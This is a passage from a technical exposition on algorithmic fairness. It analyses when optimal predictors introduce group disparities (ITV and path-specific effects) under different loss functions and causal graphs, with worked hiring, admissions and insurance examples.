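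If W is 1 or −1, then A must be 1, so W equals S and therefore the label. The best output is W, which gives a utility of 1. If W is 0, then A must be 0, and W gives no information about S. The mean label is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so an output of ŷ has an expected utility of 0.2ŷ, and the best output is 1. There are no ties, so this is the only optimal rule.

| A | S | Probability | Feature W | Label Y | Optimal prediction Ŷ |
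|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.36 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.04 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The mean label is 0.2 in both groups, because S does not depend on A, so the labels have no gap. The mean prediction is 0.2 in the group with A = 1, where every prediction is correct. It is 1 in the group with A = 0, where every prediction is 1. The gap in the predictions is 0.8, and so is ITV. (Outputs run from −1 to 1 here. In terms of rates, 60% of one group and 100% of the other receive the higher prediction.)

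The predictor adds a gap because the feature is available for only one group, so the optimal prediction for everyone in the other group is the more common label. Here, that label favours the second group. If S were 1 with probability 0.4 instead, everyone with A = 0 would get −1, and the gap would be just as large in the other direction. Similarly, a lender whose records are blank for recent immigrants would, under zero-one loss, approve all of them if most such applicants repay and reject all of them if most default.

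The size of the groups doesn't affect the result, so 0.9 could be any probability strictly between 0 and 1. If the probability that S is 1 changes from 0.6 to some p strictly between 0.5 and 1, ITV becomes 2(1 − p), which grows as the label gets harder to guess. At p = 0.5 the incentive disappears, because every output then scores zero on average when W is 0. Predictors that output 0 or 1 in that case are both optimal, with ITVs of 0 and 1 respectively. Everitt and colleagues could use a fair coin for S in their original construction because they only needed the decision to respond to A, but an incentive for ITV needs a biased S so that every optimal predictor has to guess when W is 0.

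### The remaining cases

A proof for every graph that meets the criterion has to deal with every shape that the two connecting paths can take.

Ashurst and colleagues generalise the hiring test to graphs with a directed path from W to Y. They set W equal to A, and make the label 1 with probability 0.51 when W is 1 and 0.49 when W is 0. The optimal prediction under zero-one loss is W. The gap between groups is 1 in the predictions and 0.02 in the labels, so ITV is 0.98.

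The path from W to the label may also pass through colliders, as long as other features reveal their values. An example with one extra collider has two hidden variables, S₀ and S₁, where S₀ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The features are W = A × S₀ and O = S₀ × S₁, and the label is S₁, which is again 1 with probability 0.6. O alone gives no information about the label, because it shows only whether S₀ and S₁ have the same sign. But W × O = A × S₁, because S₀ squared is 1. The predictor can therefore multiply its two features to recover the label for people with A = 1. For everyone else the product is 0 and the predictor predicts 1 as before, so ITV is again 0.8. With more colliders, the predictor multiplies more features.

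van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, describe a version of this scheme with bits in place of signs. The other observations work like an encrypted message about the label, and W is the key.

The path from A to W may share nodes with the path from W to the label. If A is not on the second path, each shared node can carry a pair of values, one for each path, so the two parts of the construction do not interfere.

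A may also lie on the path from W to the label. If it lies between W and one of the colliders, the feature that reveals that collider can replace W. Otherwise A lies beyond the last collider, and the construction uses a feature O that always equals A. The label equals A with probability 0.5, and otherwise it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is then 1 for 0.5 + 0.25 = 75% of people with A = 1 and for 25% of people with A = 0, a gap of 0.5. Under zero-one loss the optimal prediction is O, which has a gap of 1, so ITV is 0.5. Ashurst and colleagues give a label gap of 0.75 and an ITV of 0.25 for this case, but 0.75 is the rate for people with A = 1, not the difference between the groups. ITV is positive either way, so the error does not affect the theorem.

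The proof's last case, in which the path to A starts at W, also needs a small fix. It assumes that the path from W to the label has a collider, but in the graph A ← W → Y that path has none. The numbers from the directed case work here too, with A equal to W and the label equal to 1 with probability 0.51 or 0.49 depending on W.

### What the criterion can establish

Carey calls a graphical criterion complete if it rules out an incentive whenever the graph alone makes that possible. This criterion is complete, but the graph alone can seldom rule out an incentive to introduce disparity. It can do so only if every useful feature is unconnected to the protected attribute. In records about people, sex and race are connected to occupation, address, schooling and medical history, which are the kinds of features that are useful for prediction. Ashurst and colleagues list the difficulty of ruling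 out introduced disparity among their findings.

Uncertainty about the graph makes an exclusion even harder. For a fixed list of features, adding an arrow between variables in the data can create connections but never remove one, so an analyst who draws every arrow that might exist will almost always find the criterion met. An exclusion depends on certain arrows being absent. If some of the university's applicants went to single-sex schools, for example, gender would have an arrow into high school, and the exclusion for gender would fail.

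A developer can make a setup fail the criterion by withholding features from the model, but this may make its predictions less accurate. In the grade example, Everitt and colleagues remove the response incentive on race by withholding high school. This also removes any incentive for ITV, since the only remaining feature, gender, is still nonrequisite. But the model then has no useful feature, so predicting the same grade for every student is optimal.

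A model whose graph meets the criterion may still have no incentive to add group difference, as in the Berkeley variant where the optimal predictor rejects everybody. Simulation can estimate how often the incentive appears among the models a graph allows.

Where a graph fails the criterion, ties can still leave some optimal predictors with positive ITV, as in the first section's coin-toss example. In the grade example with gender as the protected attribute, suppose that grades are either high or low. Half of the men and half of the women come from a school where exactly 50% of students get high grades, and the rest come from a school where 80% do. For the first school, "high" and "low" are equally good predictions under zero-one loss, so an optimal predictor could predict "high" for that school's men and "low" for its women. It would then predict high grades for all the men and half the women,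 although 65% of each group get them, so its ITV is 0.5. The training objective neither rewards nor discourages this gap, so a chance pattern in a finite sample could be enough to make the model learn it. This cannot happen under squared error, since each combination of features that occurs has a single best output.

The theorem covers a single prediction, but some real systems make several in a row. For example, one model may screen applicants and another rank those who remain. van Merwijk and colleagues extend the underlying test for useful information to several decisions, provided that one can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing the rules used for earlier ones. One has to rerun the test after deleting each nonrequisite input, because the deletion can make another input nonrequisite. Their result is about the value of information, not group gaps, and it excludes inputs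 that are themselves earlier decisions. An earlier decision can pass the graphical test and still be worthless to observe, because the designer can fix it in advance at a known best value.

The proof of the "if" half of the theorem can also use whichever loss produces the incentive, because the utility is one of the model's functions. Its constructions all use zero-one loss or a utility with the same optimal rule. A developer normally knows which loss the model will train on, and can rule out the incentive in more cases by treating that loss as fixed.

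## How the loss function and access to the attribute change the incentive

In the hiring test, the optimal predictor greatly widens the gap under zero-one loss but leaves it unchanged under squared error. The graph meets the previous section's criterion in both cases because that criterion covers every loss function. A criterion for a specific loss can rule out more cases. Under squared error, training can reward an added gap only if the predictor would be more accurate with access to the protected attribute, so supplying the attribute removes the incentive.

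### Losses for which the mean is the best prediction

Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, call a loss P-admissible if the output with the lowest expected loss is always the mean label. Their example is 100 patients with the same symptom, 90 of whom have a certain disease. If a model receives only the symptom and trains on a P-admissible loss, its best output for these patients is 0.9.

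Expected squared error is smallest when the model outputs the mean of the labels. If the labels have mean m and the model outputs q, the expected loss is Var(Y) + (m − q)². The output affects only the second term, which is zero when q = m.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, also qualifies. It is −ln q when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − q) when the label is 0, so its expected value is −m ln q − (1 − m) ln(1 − q). The slope of this expression with respect to q is

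(q − m) / (q(1 − q))

which is negative below m and positive above it, so the minimum is again at m.

Miller and colleagues show that, for labels y between 0 and 1, a differentiable loss is P-admissible exactly when its slope with respect to the prediction q equals (q − y) times a positive factor that depends only on q. The factor is 2 for squared error and 1/(q(1 − q)) for cross-entropy. Since the factor is the same for every label, averaging the slope over the labels replaces y with their mean m, so the average slope is zero only when q = m.

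Zero-one loss does not qualify. For the 100 patients, an output of 1 is wrong ten times, while an output of 0.9 is wrong every time because no label equals 0.9. Absolute error, |Y − q|, does not qualify either, because its expected value here is 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q, which is smallest at q = 1. Both losses therefore favor rounding 0.9 up to 1.

A loss that is not P-admissible can shrink or widen a gap, even if the loss is smooth. Miller and colleagues give the example of the fourth power of the error, (Y − q)⁴. Its best output for the patients is about 0.68. In the hiring test, it would move the predictions for maths and statistics graduates to 0.503 and 0.497, shrinking the gap between men and women from 0.012 to 0.004. But if 2% of maths graduates and 1% of statistics graduates passed, the best outputs would be about 0.215 and 0.178, and the gap would grow from 0.006 to 0.022.

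### The criterion for P-admissible losses

Ashurst and colleagues prove that, under a P-admissible loss, a graph is compatible with an incentive for positive ITV only if

- some requisite feature is d-connected to A, as the criterion for arbitrary losses requires,
- A is not itself a feature, and
- A is d-connected to the utility node U given the features.

The prediction adds no information beyond the features, so the last requirement amounts to A being d-connected to the label given the features.

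The previous section dealt with graphs in which no requisite feature is connected to A. For the two new requirements, suppose that A is a feature, or that the features F d-separate A from the label. Then for any group a:

1. E(Ŷ | a) = E( E(Y | F) | a ). Because the loss is P-admissible, it is optimal to predict the mean label for people with the same features.
2. = E( E(Y | F, a) | a ). Learning the group does not change the mean label once the features are known.
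3. = E(Y | a). Averaging over the features of the group's members gives the group's mean label.

Step 2 is the one that fails in other graphs. It holds if A is a feature, because F then includes the group, or if F d-separates A from Y. Otherwise, men and women with the same features may have different mean labels, but a predictor without access to A has to give them the same output.

The proof shows that the mean prediction equals the mean label in every group, so ITV is zero. Squared error and cross-entropy also each have only one optimal predictor, so no tied alternative could add a gap between groups.

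In the hiring test, degree blocks the only path from gender to the test result. Under squared error, no model with that graph creates an incentive to add a gap, whatever the pass rates are. The same is true of the Berkeley model when department is the only feature.

### Value of information

The requirement that A be d-connected to U given the features also determines whether A could have value of information. A variable's value of information is how much the lowest achievable loss falls when the predictor can see that variable. Everitt and colleagues define it by adding an arrow from the variable to Ŷ and checking whether the best achievable utility rises. The variable must not be a descendant of Ŷ, since the new arrow would then create a cycle. They prove that a graph allows a variable to have value of information if and only if the variable would be a requisite feature after the arrow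 is added. If A is not yet a feature, this is the same condition as in the theorem.

Ashurst and colleagues use this to explain why fair labels can lead to unfair predictions under a P-admissible loss. The features carry information about both the group and the label, and the predictor cannot separate the two without knowing the group.

Under squared error, the value of information of A is the average of (E(Y | F, A) − E(Y | F))², which measures how badly step 2 fails. This also limits the size of the added gap. Within a group, the average of a squared difference is at least the square of the average difference, and here the average difference is the distance between the group's mean label and its mean prediction. With two groups that make up shares p and 1 − p of the population, it follows that

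value of information of A ≥ p(1 − p) × ITV²

whenever ITV is positive. If the groups are equally large, a predictor that adds 10 percentage points to a gap misses a reduction in squared error of at least 0.0025. That is a small number, so a developer who tries the model with and without A and sees almost no difference in accuracy cannot conclude that leaving A out is harmless.

### The music course in numbers

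The music course from the first section, with its graph A → T ← M → Y, meets all the conditions. As before, half of each sex have high aptitude, and the first test is biased only against women with high aptitude, 10% of whom fail it. In the version by Ashurst and colleagues, 95% of students with high aptitude pass the final test, as do 5% of students with low aptitude, regardless of sex. So 50% of each sex pass it, and the labels have no gap between the sexes.

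If a share h of a set of students has high aptitude, a share 0.05 + 0.9h of the set will pass the final test. Of the 1,000 students who passed the first test in the earlier table of counts, 950 have high aptitude, so the best prediction for them under squared error is 0.905. Of the 1,000 who failed, 50 have high aptitude, so the best prediction is 0.095. A predictor that also receives A can give a different output for each of the four sets of students below.

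| | Share of own sex | With high aptitude | Zero-one loss | Squared error | Squared error, A included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who passed the first test | 52.5% | 95.2% | 1 | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Men who failed it | 47.5% | 0% | 0 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Women who passed it | 47.5% | 94.7% | 1 | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Women who failed it | 52.5% | 9.5% | 0 | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Mean for men | | | 0.525 | 0.520 | 0.500 |
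| Mean for women | | | 0.475 | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| ITV | | | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |

Ashurst and colleagues report the same three values of ITV. But for men who failed the first test, they print a prediction of 0.01 when A is included. Their own probabilities give 0.05, because all these men have low aptitude. A prediction of 0.01 would lower the men's mean prediction to 0.481, and ITV would no longer be zero.

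Step 2 fails here. Among students who failed the first test, the mean label is 0.095 overall, but 0.05 for men and 0.136 for women. Without A, the predictions are too high for these men and too low for these women. Including A lowers the expected squared error by about 1%, from 0.0860 to 0.0851.

Under zero-one loss, the optimal predictor is the same with or without A because all four scores stay on the same side of one half. A therefore has no value of information, but ITV is still 0.05. This shows that the link between added gaps and the value of A depends on the loss being P-admissible.

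More information can also widen the gap. With no features, the squared-error predictor would output 0.5 for everybody and have no gap. Adding the first test result makes it much more accurate but creates a 4-point gap, which adding A then removes.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern, called presentation shift, in which an outcome is equally common in every group but its signs differ between groups. Suppose 10% of men and 10% of women have a disease. A symptom appears in 90% of the men who have it, 60% of the women who have it, and 10% of healthy people. A squared-error predictor that uses only the symptom gives men an average risk of 10.6% and women 9.4%. Among people without the symptom, 4.7% of women and 1.2% of men are ill, but all of them score 3.0%.

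### Graphs that meet the conditions without an incentive

Ashurst and colleagues prove that the conditions are necessary, but not that they are sufficient, and no later proof of sufficiency seems to have appeared. Their construction for the general criterion cannot provide one. In the collider model W = A × S, the optimal output under squared error is 0.2 when W is 0, so both groups have a mean prediction of 0.2 and ITV is zero. The graph meets every condition, but in this model the size of W already reveals A, so learning A would add nothing.

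That example uses one set of functions, and other functions on the same graph do produce an incentive. But with only two groups, some graphs never produce one, whatever the functions. One such graph is W ← A → Y, where the only feature, W, is an effect of A. For example, an applicant's sex (A) could influence both their first name (W) and a biased hiring decision (Y). This graph meets all the conditions, but under squared error the optimal prediction for each name is a weighted average of the men's and women's hiring rates, so it lies between the two. Each group's mean prediction also lies between those rates, so the gap in mean predictions can't exceed the gap in hiring rates.

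A third group changes this. Suppose equal numbers of people apply from three countries. Half of the applicants from each of the first two countries pass a test, and 90% of those from the third pass. The model's only input is the applicant's language, which the second and third countries share. It predicts 0.5 for applicants from the first country and 0.7 for those from the other two. Applicants from the first two countries pass at the same rate, but their mean predictions differ by 0.2. Whether the conditions are sufficient may therefore depend on how many values A can take.

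### Giving the predictor the attribute

A corollary of the theorem is that if A is a feature and the loss is P-admissible, no model has an incentive for positive ITV. Step 2 then holds trivially for any causal structure and any probabilities, so a developer can apply the corollary without knowing the graph.

This conflicts with the common advice of "fairness through unawareness", which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) define in *Counterfactual Fairness* as the view that an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes. The usual objection is that other features can stand in for A, as a neighbourhood can for race. In the music course, the predictor without A adds a gap even though A alone carries no information about the label.

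Kusner and colleagues had already found this effect in a linear model. An insurer wants to predict accidents, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also makes people more likely to choose red cars, X. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The equations are

X = αA + βU and Y = γU

Suppose the three coefficients and the variances of A and U are all 1, with A equal to 1 for one race and −1 for the other. The best linear predictor from X alone is X/2, or (A + U)/2, so the average predictions for the two races differ by 1 although their accident rates are the same. The best predictor from both X and A is X − A, which equals U. The negative coefficient on A cancels the influence of race on the choice of car. Chiappa and Isaac apply the same algebra to a linear version of the music course in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint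 on Fairness* (2019). Ashurst and colleagues extend the result for group averages to nonlinear models.

The corollary assumes an optimal predictor, but a weaker version holds for some simple models. A linear regression trained on squared error, or a logistic regression trained on cross-entropy, fits a separate coefficient for the group. If the model also has an intercept and no penalty on the size of its coefficients, the slope of the loss with respect to the group coefficient is zero at the minimum, and the errors within each group add up to zero. Each group's mean prediction therefore equals its mean label on the training data, even if the model predicts individual labels badly. More generally, Miller and colleagues show that a model too simple to output the conditional means will come as close to them as it can, as measured by the training loss. That alone does not guarantee that each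 group's mean prediction equals its mean label.

The corollary also covers only the attribute that the model receives, so a predictor with access to sex can still add a gap between age groups. The model must also receive A when it makes the prediction, not just during training. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* discusses methods that use the attribute in training but produce a classifier that does not use it. If such a method kept squared error as its only objective, the best classifier without A would still be E(Y | F), with the same added gap as before.

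### Who gains and who loses

In the linear insurance example, race shifts everyone's X by a fixed amount, so subtracting that amount corrects each person's prediction. The bias in the music course affects only a tenth of the women with high aptitude, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other women who failed. Including A can therefore correct the average prediction for women without correcting individual predictions.

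Women who passed the first test score slightly lower when A is included, at 0.903 instead of 0.905. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that able women who passed may consider this unfair. The women who failed gain, going from 0.095 to 0.136, but 475 of those 525 women have low aptitude. Averaging the scores by aptitude shows how little the correction does for the women whom the first test wronged:

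| | Men, A left out | Women, A left out | Men, A included | Women, A included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High aptitude | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.907 | 0.826 |
| Low aptitude | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.174 |

Women with high aptitude remain 8 points behind men with high aptitude. The averages for men and women become equal because women with low aptitude, who previously scored the same as men with low aptitude, are now 8 points ahead of them. ITV can therefore be zero even when there are two large errors in opposite directions. A better first test would help women with high aptitude more than access to A does.

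The stronger objection to including A concerns labels that are themselves unfair. The corollary makes the mean predictions match the mean labels, so it reproduces any gap in the labels in full. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts students' success after graduation. Talent affects both their academic record and their later success, and so does gender, through discrimination. In the linear version, X = αA + βU as before, but now Y = γU + ηA. The record and gender together reveal talent exactly, so the best predictor is γU + ηA, and the whole effect of discrimination on success reappears in the predictions. (The formula in their paper has a different coefficient on U, apparently because it omits part of the covariance between X and Y, but their conclusion that the predictor remains unfair is right.)

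Leaving gender out can make the gap smaller or larger. With α, β, γ and the variances again equal to 1, and A equal to 1 for men and −1 for women, the label gap is 2η, while the gap in the predictions from X alone is 1 + η. If η is 3, leaving gender out reduces the gap from 6 to 4. If η is 0.2, it increases the gap from 0.4 to 1.2. A developer who distrusts the labels would have to know how strongly discrimination affects the features compared with the labels to choose between the two predictors based on the gap.

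A smaller gap is not always better. Pfohl and colleagues use "label shift" for cases where an outcome is more common in one group but shows itself the same way in every group. Suppose that 10% of men and 20% of women have a disease, and that a symptom appears in 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people of either sex. Without access to sex, a squared-error predictor gives men an average risk of 12.6% and women 17.4%. It roughly halves the gap by overstating men's risk and understating women's. If the scores determine who gets a follow-up test, including sex as an input helps the women.

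Pfohl and colleagues expect access to A to improve prediction whenever Y depends on A given the other features. They restrict their analysis to settings where accurate prediction for every group is the right goal, which is reasonable for a diagnosis that doctors later confirm but much harder to defend when the labels record the decisions of biased officials.

### From scores to decisions

Many systems turn the score into a yes-or-no decision. Thresholding the score at one half gives the optimal predictor for zero-one loss, which restores the incentive that the P-admissible loss had removed. In the music course, a model trained on squared error with access to A has an ITV of zero when its users work with the scores themselves. If they instead admit everyone with a score above one half, they admit the students who passed the first test, and ITV is 0.05 again.

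Ashurst and colleagues suggest admitting each student with a probability equal to their score, which preserves the group averages. Each group's expected admission rate is then its mean score, and ITV stays at zero. But randomising reduces accuracy. In the music course, the decisions would match the final result 83% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the threshold. Two students with identical records could also receive different decisions. The problem does not arise when the output is naturally a number, such as the amount an insurer pays on a claim.

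Access to A can make a thresholded gap worse. The company's model in the earlier example, which hires every man and no woman, receives gender as an input. If gender were the only information available, a model without it would have to treat everyone alike.

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, make a more general case for leaving A out. They consider scores that are calibrated within each group. If the advantaged group has at least as large a share of its members as the other group at every score above the threshold, and at most as large a share at every score below it, then the gap in decisions is at least as large as the gap in labels. When a person's score crosses the threshold, the decision changes by 1, though the score usually changes by much less.

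They argue that logistic regression is especially prone to this. The model adds a fixed amount for group membership to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and converts the result into a probability. An amount that raises a score from 0.90 to 0.95 also raises a score from 0.50 to 0.68. A group coefficient that fits a modest average difference can therefore produce a large difference among people near the threshold, where it changes the most decisions. In the census and employment data that Höltgen and Oliver examined, leaving A out reduced the gap in decisions and lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

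The corollary concerns mean scores, while Höltgen and Oliver measure thresholded decisions, so their result does not contradict it. The argument for including A is strongest when the labels are trustworthy and people use the scores as they are. Once a threshold is applied, the corollary guarantees nothing, and the developer has to compare the decisions of both models.

Public attitudes also seem to depend on the consequences. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* reports a study of attitudes toward algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Most respondents disliked the use of race and gender in these estimates, but support rose substantially after they read a short passage explaining that excluding these attributes could lead to higher detention rates for Black and female defendants. The effect was similar among the general public, computer scientists and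 lawyers.

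## Effects added along particular causal paths

ITV cannot show which causal paths a predictor has strengthened or weakened. This requires splitting the influence of A by path in both the labels and the predictions, then comparing the two.

### Changing an attribute along some arrows only

A path-specific effect (PSE) is the change in a variable's mean when A changes along chosen arrows of the graph but keeps its baseline value along all the others. For a set of arrows P, a baseline group a₀ and a comparison group a₁, the calculation goes like this:

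1. Draw the noise and compute every variable with A set to a₀.
2. Go through the variables again, causes before effects, with A set to a₁. Where an input arrives along an arrow in P, use its new value. Where it arrives along any other arrow, use its value from step 1.
3. Take the difference between the new and old values of the variable of interest, and average it over the noise.

If P contains every arrow, the result is A's total effect. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) uses a variant whose baseline is each person's actual group rather than one group for everybody.

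Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give the example of hiring for construction work. An applicant's gender influences how many children they have, their score on a strength test and, through prejudice, the hiring decision. The number of children also influences the test score and the decision. To isolate the path gender → test → decision for a man, one recomputes his test score as if he were a woman with the same number of children, then recomputes the decision using the new score but his actual gender and number of children.

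Ashurst and colleagues define the path-specific introduced effect (PSIE) by analogy with ITV. If P contains paths from A to the prediction and the corresponding paths from A to the label, then

PSIE = |PSE(Ŷ)| − |PSE(Y)|

### Two equally valuable degrees

Suppose a model learns to imitate the scores that human reviewers give to job applicants. Applicants have a degree in maths or statistics, and both degrees are worth 5 points. The reviewers are biased and add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men and women apply in equal numbers, but 80% of the mathematicians are men and 80% of the statisticians are women. In the causal diagram, sex therefore has an arrow to degree and another to the human score. The model receives only the degree as input and trains on squared error.

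The optimal predictor gives each degree its average human score:

- maths: 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6
- statistics: 5 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 4.4

With men as the baseline, changing sex only along the path through degree lowers the share of mathematicians from 80% to 20%. This lowers the mean prediction from 5.36 to 4.64, an effect of size 0.72. The same change has no effect on the human scores, because the reviewers value the degrees equally. The PSIE through degree is therefore 0.72.

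ITV, by contrast, is −1.28. Men average 6 in the human scores and women average 4, and the predictor reduces this gap from 2 to 0.72. It removes a direct effect of 2 and adds an effect of 0.72 through degree, but ITV measures only the net change.

If the model also receives sex, the optimal predictor outputs 6 for every man and 4 for every woman. This removes the effect through degree but reproduces the full direct gap of 2. The developer can therefore choose between a large, visible bias and a smaller one hidden in the value the model gives each degree. The hidden bias also affects different people. Removing sex as an input lowers the prediction for a male statistician by 1.6 points and raises it for a female mathematician by 1.6, but raises it by only 0.4 for a female statistician, the most typical woman in the data. An auditor who checked only whether the model uses sex would approve the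 model that underrates statistics degrees.

Ashurst and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the labels are fair. Suppose the two-point difference came from coding experience, which more men have and which matters for the job. Every effect on the human scores would then be defensible, but a model given only degrees would still mark down statistics because it has more women. Giving the model coding experience would be a better remedy than giving it sex. If coding experience fully accounts for the difference, a model that receives it gains no accuracy by distinguishing between the degrees.

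Like ITV, PSIE does not detect when an effect changes direction. Suppose reviewers consider statistics worth 5.3 and maths 4.7, and are biased as before. Women then have an advantage of 0.36 in the human scores through their degrees. The optimal predictor that sees only degrees outputs 4.7 for statistics and 5.3 for maths, which turns this advantage into a disadvantage of 0.36. The effect is the same size in both cases, so PSIE is zero.

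### Which graphs allow an added path effect

The graphical criterion closely resembles the one for ITV under arbitrary losses. Ashurst and colleagues prove that a graph is compatible with a model in which every optimal predictor has positive PSIE if and only if P contains a directed path from A through some requisite feature W to Ŷ. (W may be A itself.)

For the "only if" direction, suppose that P contains no such path. By the lemma behind the ITV criterion, some optimal predictor uses only requisite features. Changing A along P does not alter the values this predictor receives from those features, so its output stays the same and PSE(Ŷ) = 0. PSIE is then −|PSE(Y)|, which cannot be positive.

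The proof of the converse reuses the models built for the ITV criterion. In those models, A influences the prediction along a single path, so changing A along P changes the prediction by the full gap between the two groups' predictions. The effect on the label along P is either zero or the whole label gap. PSIE is therefore at least as large as ITV, which is positive by construction.

This argument has a gap when both A and W are features. The simplest construction makes W an exact copy of A, so an optimal predictor could use A directly and ignore W. A noisy copy fixes this. Let W equal A 90% of the time and follow a fair coin otherwise, and let the label be 1 with probability 0.51 if W is 1 and 0.49 if W is 0. Under zero-one loss, the only optimal prediction is W, whatever the value of A. The effect of A through W is then 0.9 on the predictions but 0.018 on the labels.

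The criterion for PSIE is stricter than the one for ITV because it requires a directed path. In the earlier ADHD example, the predictor's only feature was family income, which diagnosis did not affect. PSIE is therefore zero for every choice of paths, even though ITV is positive.

For P-admissible losses, such as squared error, Ashurst and colleagues show that the condition is the same as for arbitrary losses if P contains paths to the prediction but none to the label. They leave open whether other choices of P require a stricter condition.

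In the hiring test, the path through degree meets the criterion, but under squared error no model with that graph has an incentive for positive PSIE through degree. The predictions equal the pass rates, so changing sex along that path moves the mean prediction exactly as much as the mean label. The same reasoning works whenever the features are exactly the label's direct causes, as they are in the degrees example once the model receives sex. This condition is sufficient to rule out the incentive, but it is not a general criterion.

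Under squared error, supplying A always removes ITV, but it does not always remove an added path effect. In the music course, sex influences the first test but not the final one, so it has no effect on the labels along any path. Changing sex from male to female only along the arrow into the first test lowers the mean prediction by 0.041 if the model does not receive sex, and by 0.043 if it does. ITV is zero in the second case because the model also raises women's predictions directly, which offsets the effect of the biased test. An added effect can therefore be a correction, depending on what else the predictor does.

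### Fair paths, unfair paths and proxies

Analysts who use path-specific effects usually sort the paths from A into fair and unfair ones. In the Berkeley admissions case, the usual view is that a direct effect of gender would be unfair but an effect through the choice of department would not. The same path can also be acceptable for one employer and discriminatory for another. For example, Nabi and Shpitser consider a strength test reasonable for construction work but not for accounting.

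The law has a similar scale. Plečko and Bareinboim, in the work that supplied the Berkeley model, link the doctrine of disparate treatment to the requirement that the protected attribute have no direct effect on a decision. Disparate impact, in its extreme form, requires that the attribute have no effect at all. "Business necessity", the defence that a practice matters for the job, determines where a case falls between the two.

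Ashurst and colleagues argue that one should not judge whether a path to the prediction is justified before considering how training produced the predictor. In the degrees example, degree is a reasonable basis for a score. The path through degree carries no effect in the human scores, but it carries part of the reviewers' bias in the predictions, even when the predictor uses only degree. An effect may be justified if it is the size found in the labels, but not merely because it passes through a reasonable variable.

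In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) describe two attitudes to causal paths from A to the prediction. A sceptic objects to every path unless it passes through a "resolving variable", which A influences in a way we accept. A benevolent observer accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name or the language spoken at home. The paper formally defines a predictor as showing no proxy discrimination if intervening on the proxy doesn't change the distribution of its predictions.

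A predictor can sometimes remove proxy discrimination by using the proxy as an input. Suppose a feature X depends on a proxy Q through the term βQ. A linear predictor that uses X − βQ subtracts Q's contribution to X, so intervening on Q does not change its output. Any influence of A on X that does not pass through Q remains.

The graph doesn't show whether a variable is a proxy or a resolving variable, and Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that we choose which to call it. Ashurst and colleagues suggest using PSIE as evidence for the choice, because a variable that carries more of A's influence to the prediction than to the label is behaving like a proxy. A variable can also be partly a proxy. Suppose a maths degree is worth 5.5 points and a statistics degree 4.5, with the same biased reviewers. The predictor outputs 6.1 and 3.9, a difference of 2.2, of which 1 reflects the value of the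 degrees and 1.2 reflects the sex of the people who hold them. The whole 2.2 counts as discrimination if we call degree a proxy, and none of it does if we call degree a resolving variable. PSIE measures only the excess, and is 0.72 as before.

PSIE misses proxies that A does not cause. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, imagine a loan clerk who sets interest rates by salary and, illegally, by race. A model trained on the clerk's decisions without race uses the applicant's zip code instead, with a weight that grows with the correlation between zip code and race, although the clerk never considered zip codes. They call this induced discrimination, and define it by comparing a feature's influence on the original decisions with its influence on the model's. This definition does not depend on why race and zip code are associated.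 If a third factor caused the association and race had no effect on where people live, the PSIE through zip code would be zero, even though the model used zip codes and the clerk did not.

### What happens when training suppresses a path

Several methods train predictors to exclude effects that their users consider unfair. Nabi and Shpitser choose the best-fitting model among those whose estimated effect along the unfair paths stays within set bounds. Ashurst and colleagues warn that such a constraint can move the effect onto a path the user considers fair.

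In the degrees example, the direct effect of sex is its coefficient in a linear regression of the human score on sex and degree. Nabi and Shpitser note that forcing this coefficient to zero is the same as dropping sex from the regression. Doing so gives the predictor with outputs of 5.6 and 4.4, which removes the direct effect but adds an effect of 0.72 through degree. To score a new applicant, the simplest version of their method averages over variables such as the degree, because the applicant comes from the actual, unfair population rather than the corrected one. Every man would then score 5.36 and every woman 4.64, whatever their degree, so the gap of 0.72 would remain.

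A more flexible model can satisfy the constraint in a stranger way. In *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, Nabi and Benkeser (2024) derive closed-form solutions for the most accurate predictor under such constraints, for squared error and cross-entropy. They describe these solutions as adjustments to the unconstrained optimum. In the degrees example, one can calculate the best predictor directly. The table includes the best predictor that receives both inputs and must have an average direct effect of zero, with men as the baseline. The last column gives the mean squared error against the human scores.

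| Predictor | Men, maths | Men, statistics | Women, maths | Women, statistics | Gap | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree and sex | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Degree and sex, direct effect held at zero | 5.53 | 5.53 | 5.88 | 4.12 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| Degree only | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 5 for everybody | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

With men as the baseline, the direct effect is averaged over men's degrees, and most men studied maths. The few women with maths degrees therefore count heavily in the average. The constrained predictor brings the direct effect to zero by scoring these women too high, while women with statistics degrees score 4.12. The effect through degree, measured from the same baseline, is also zero because men score 5.53 with either degree. But the gap between men and women is 1.06. The two effects do not add up to this total because the predictor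 values a degree differently for men and women.

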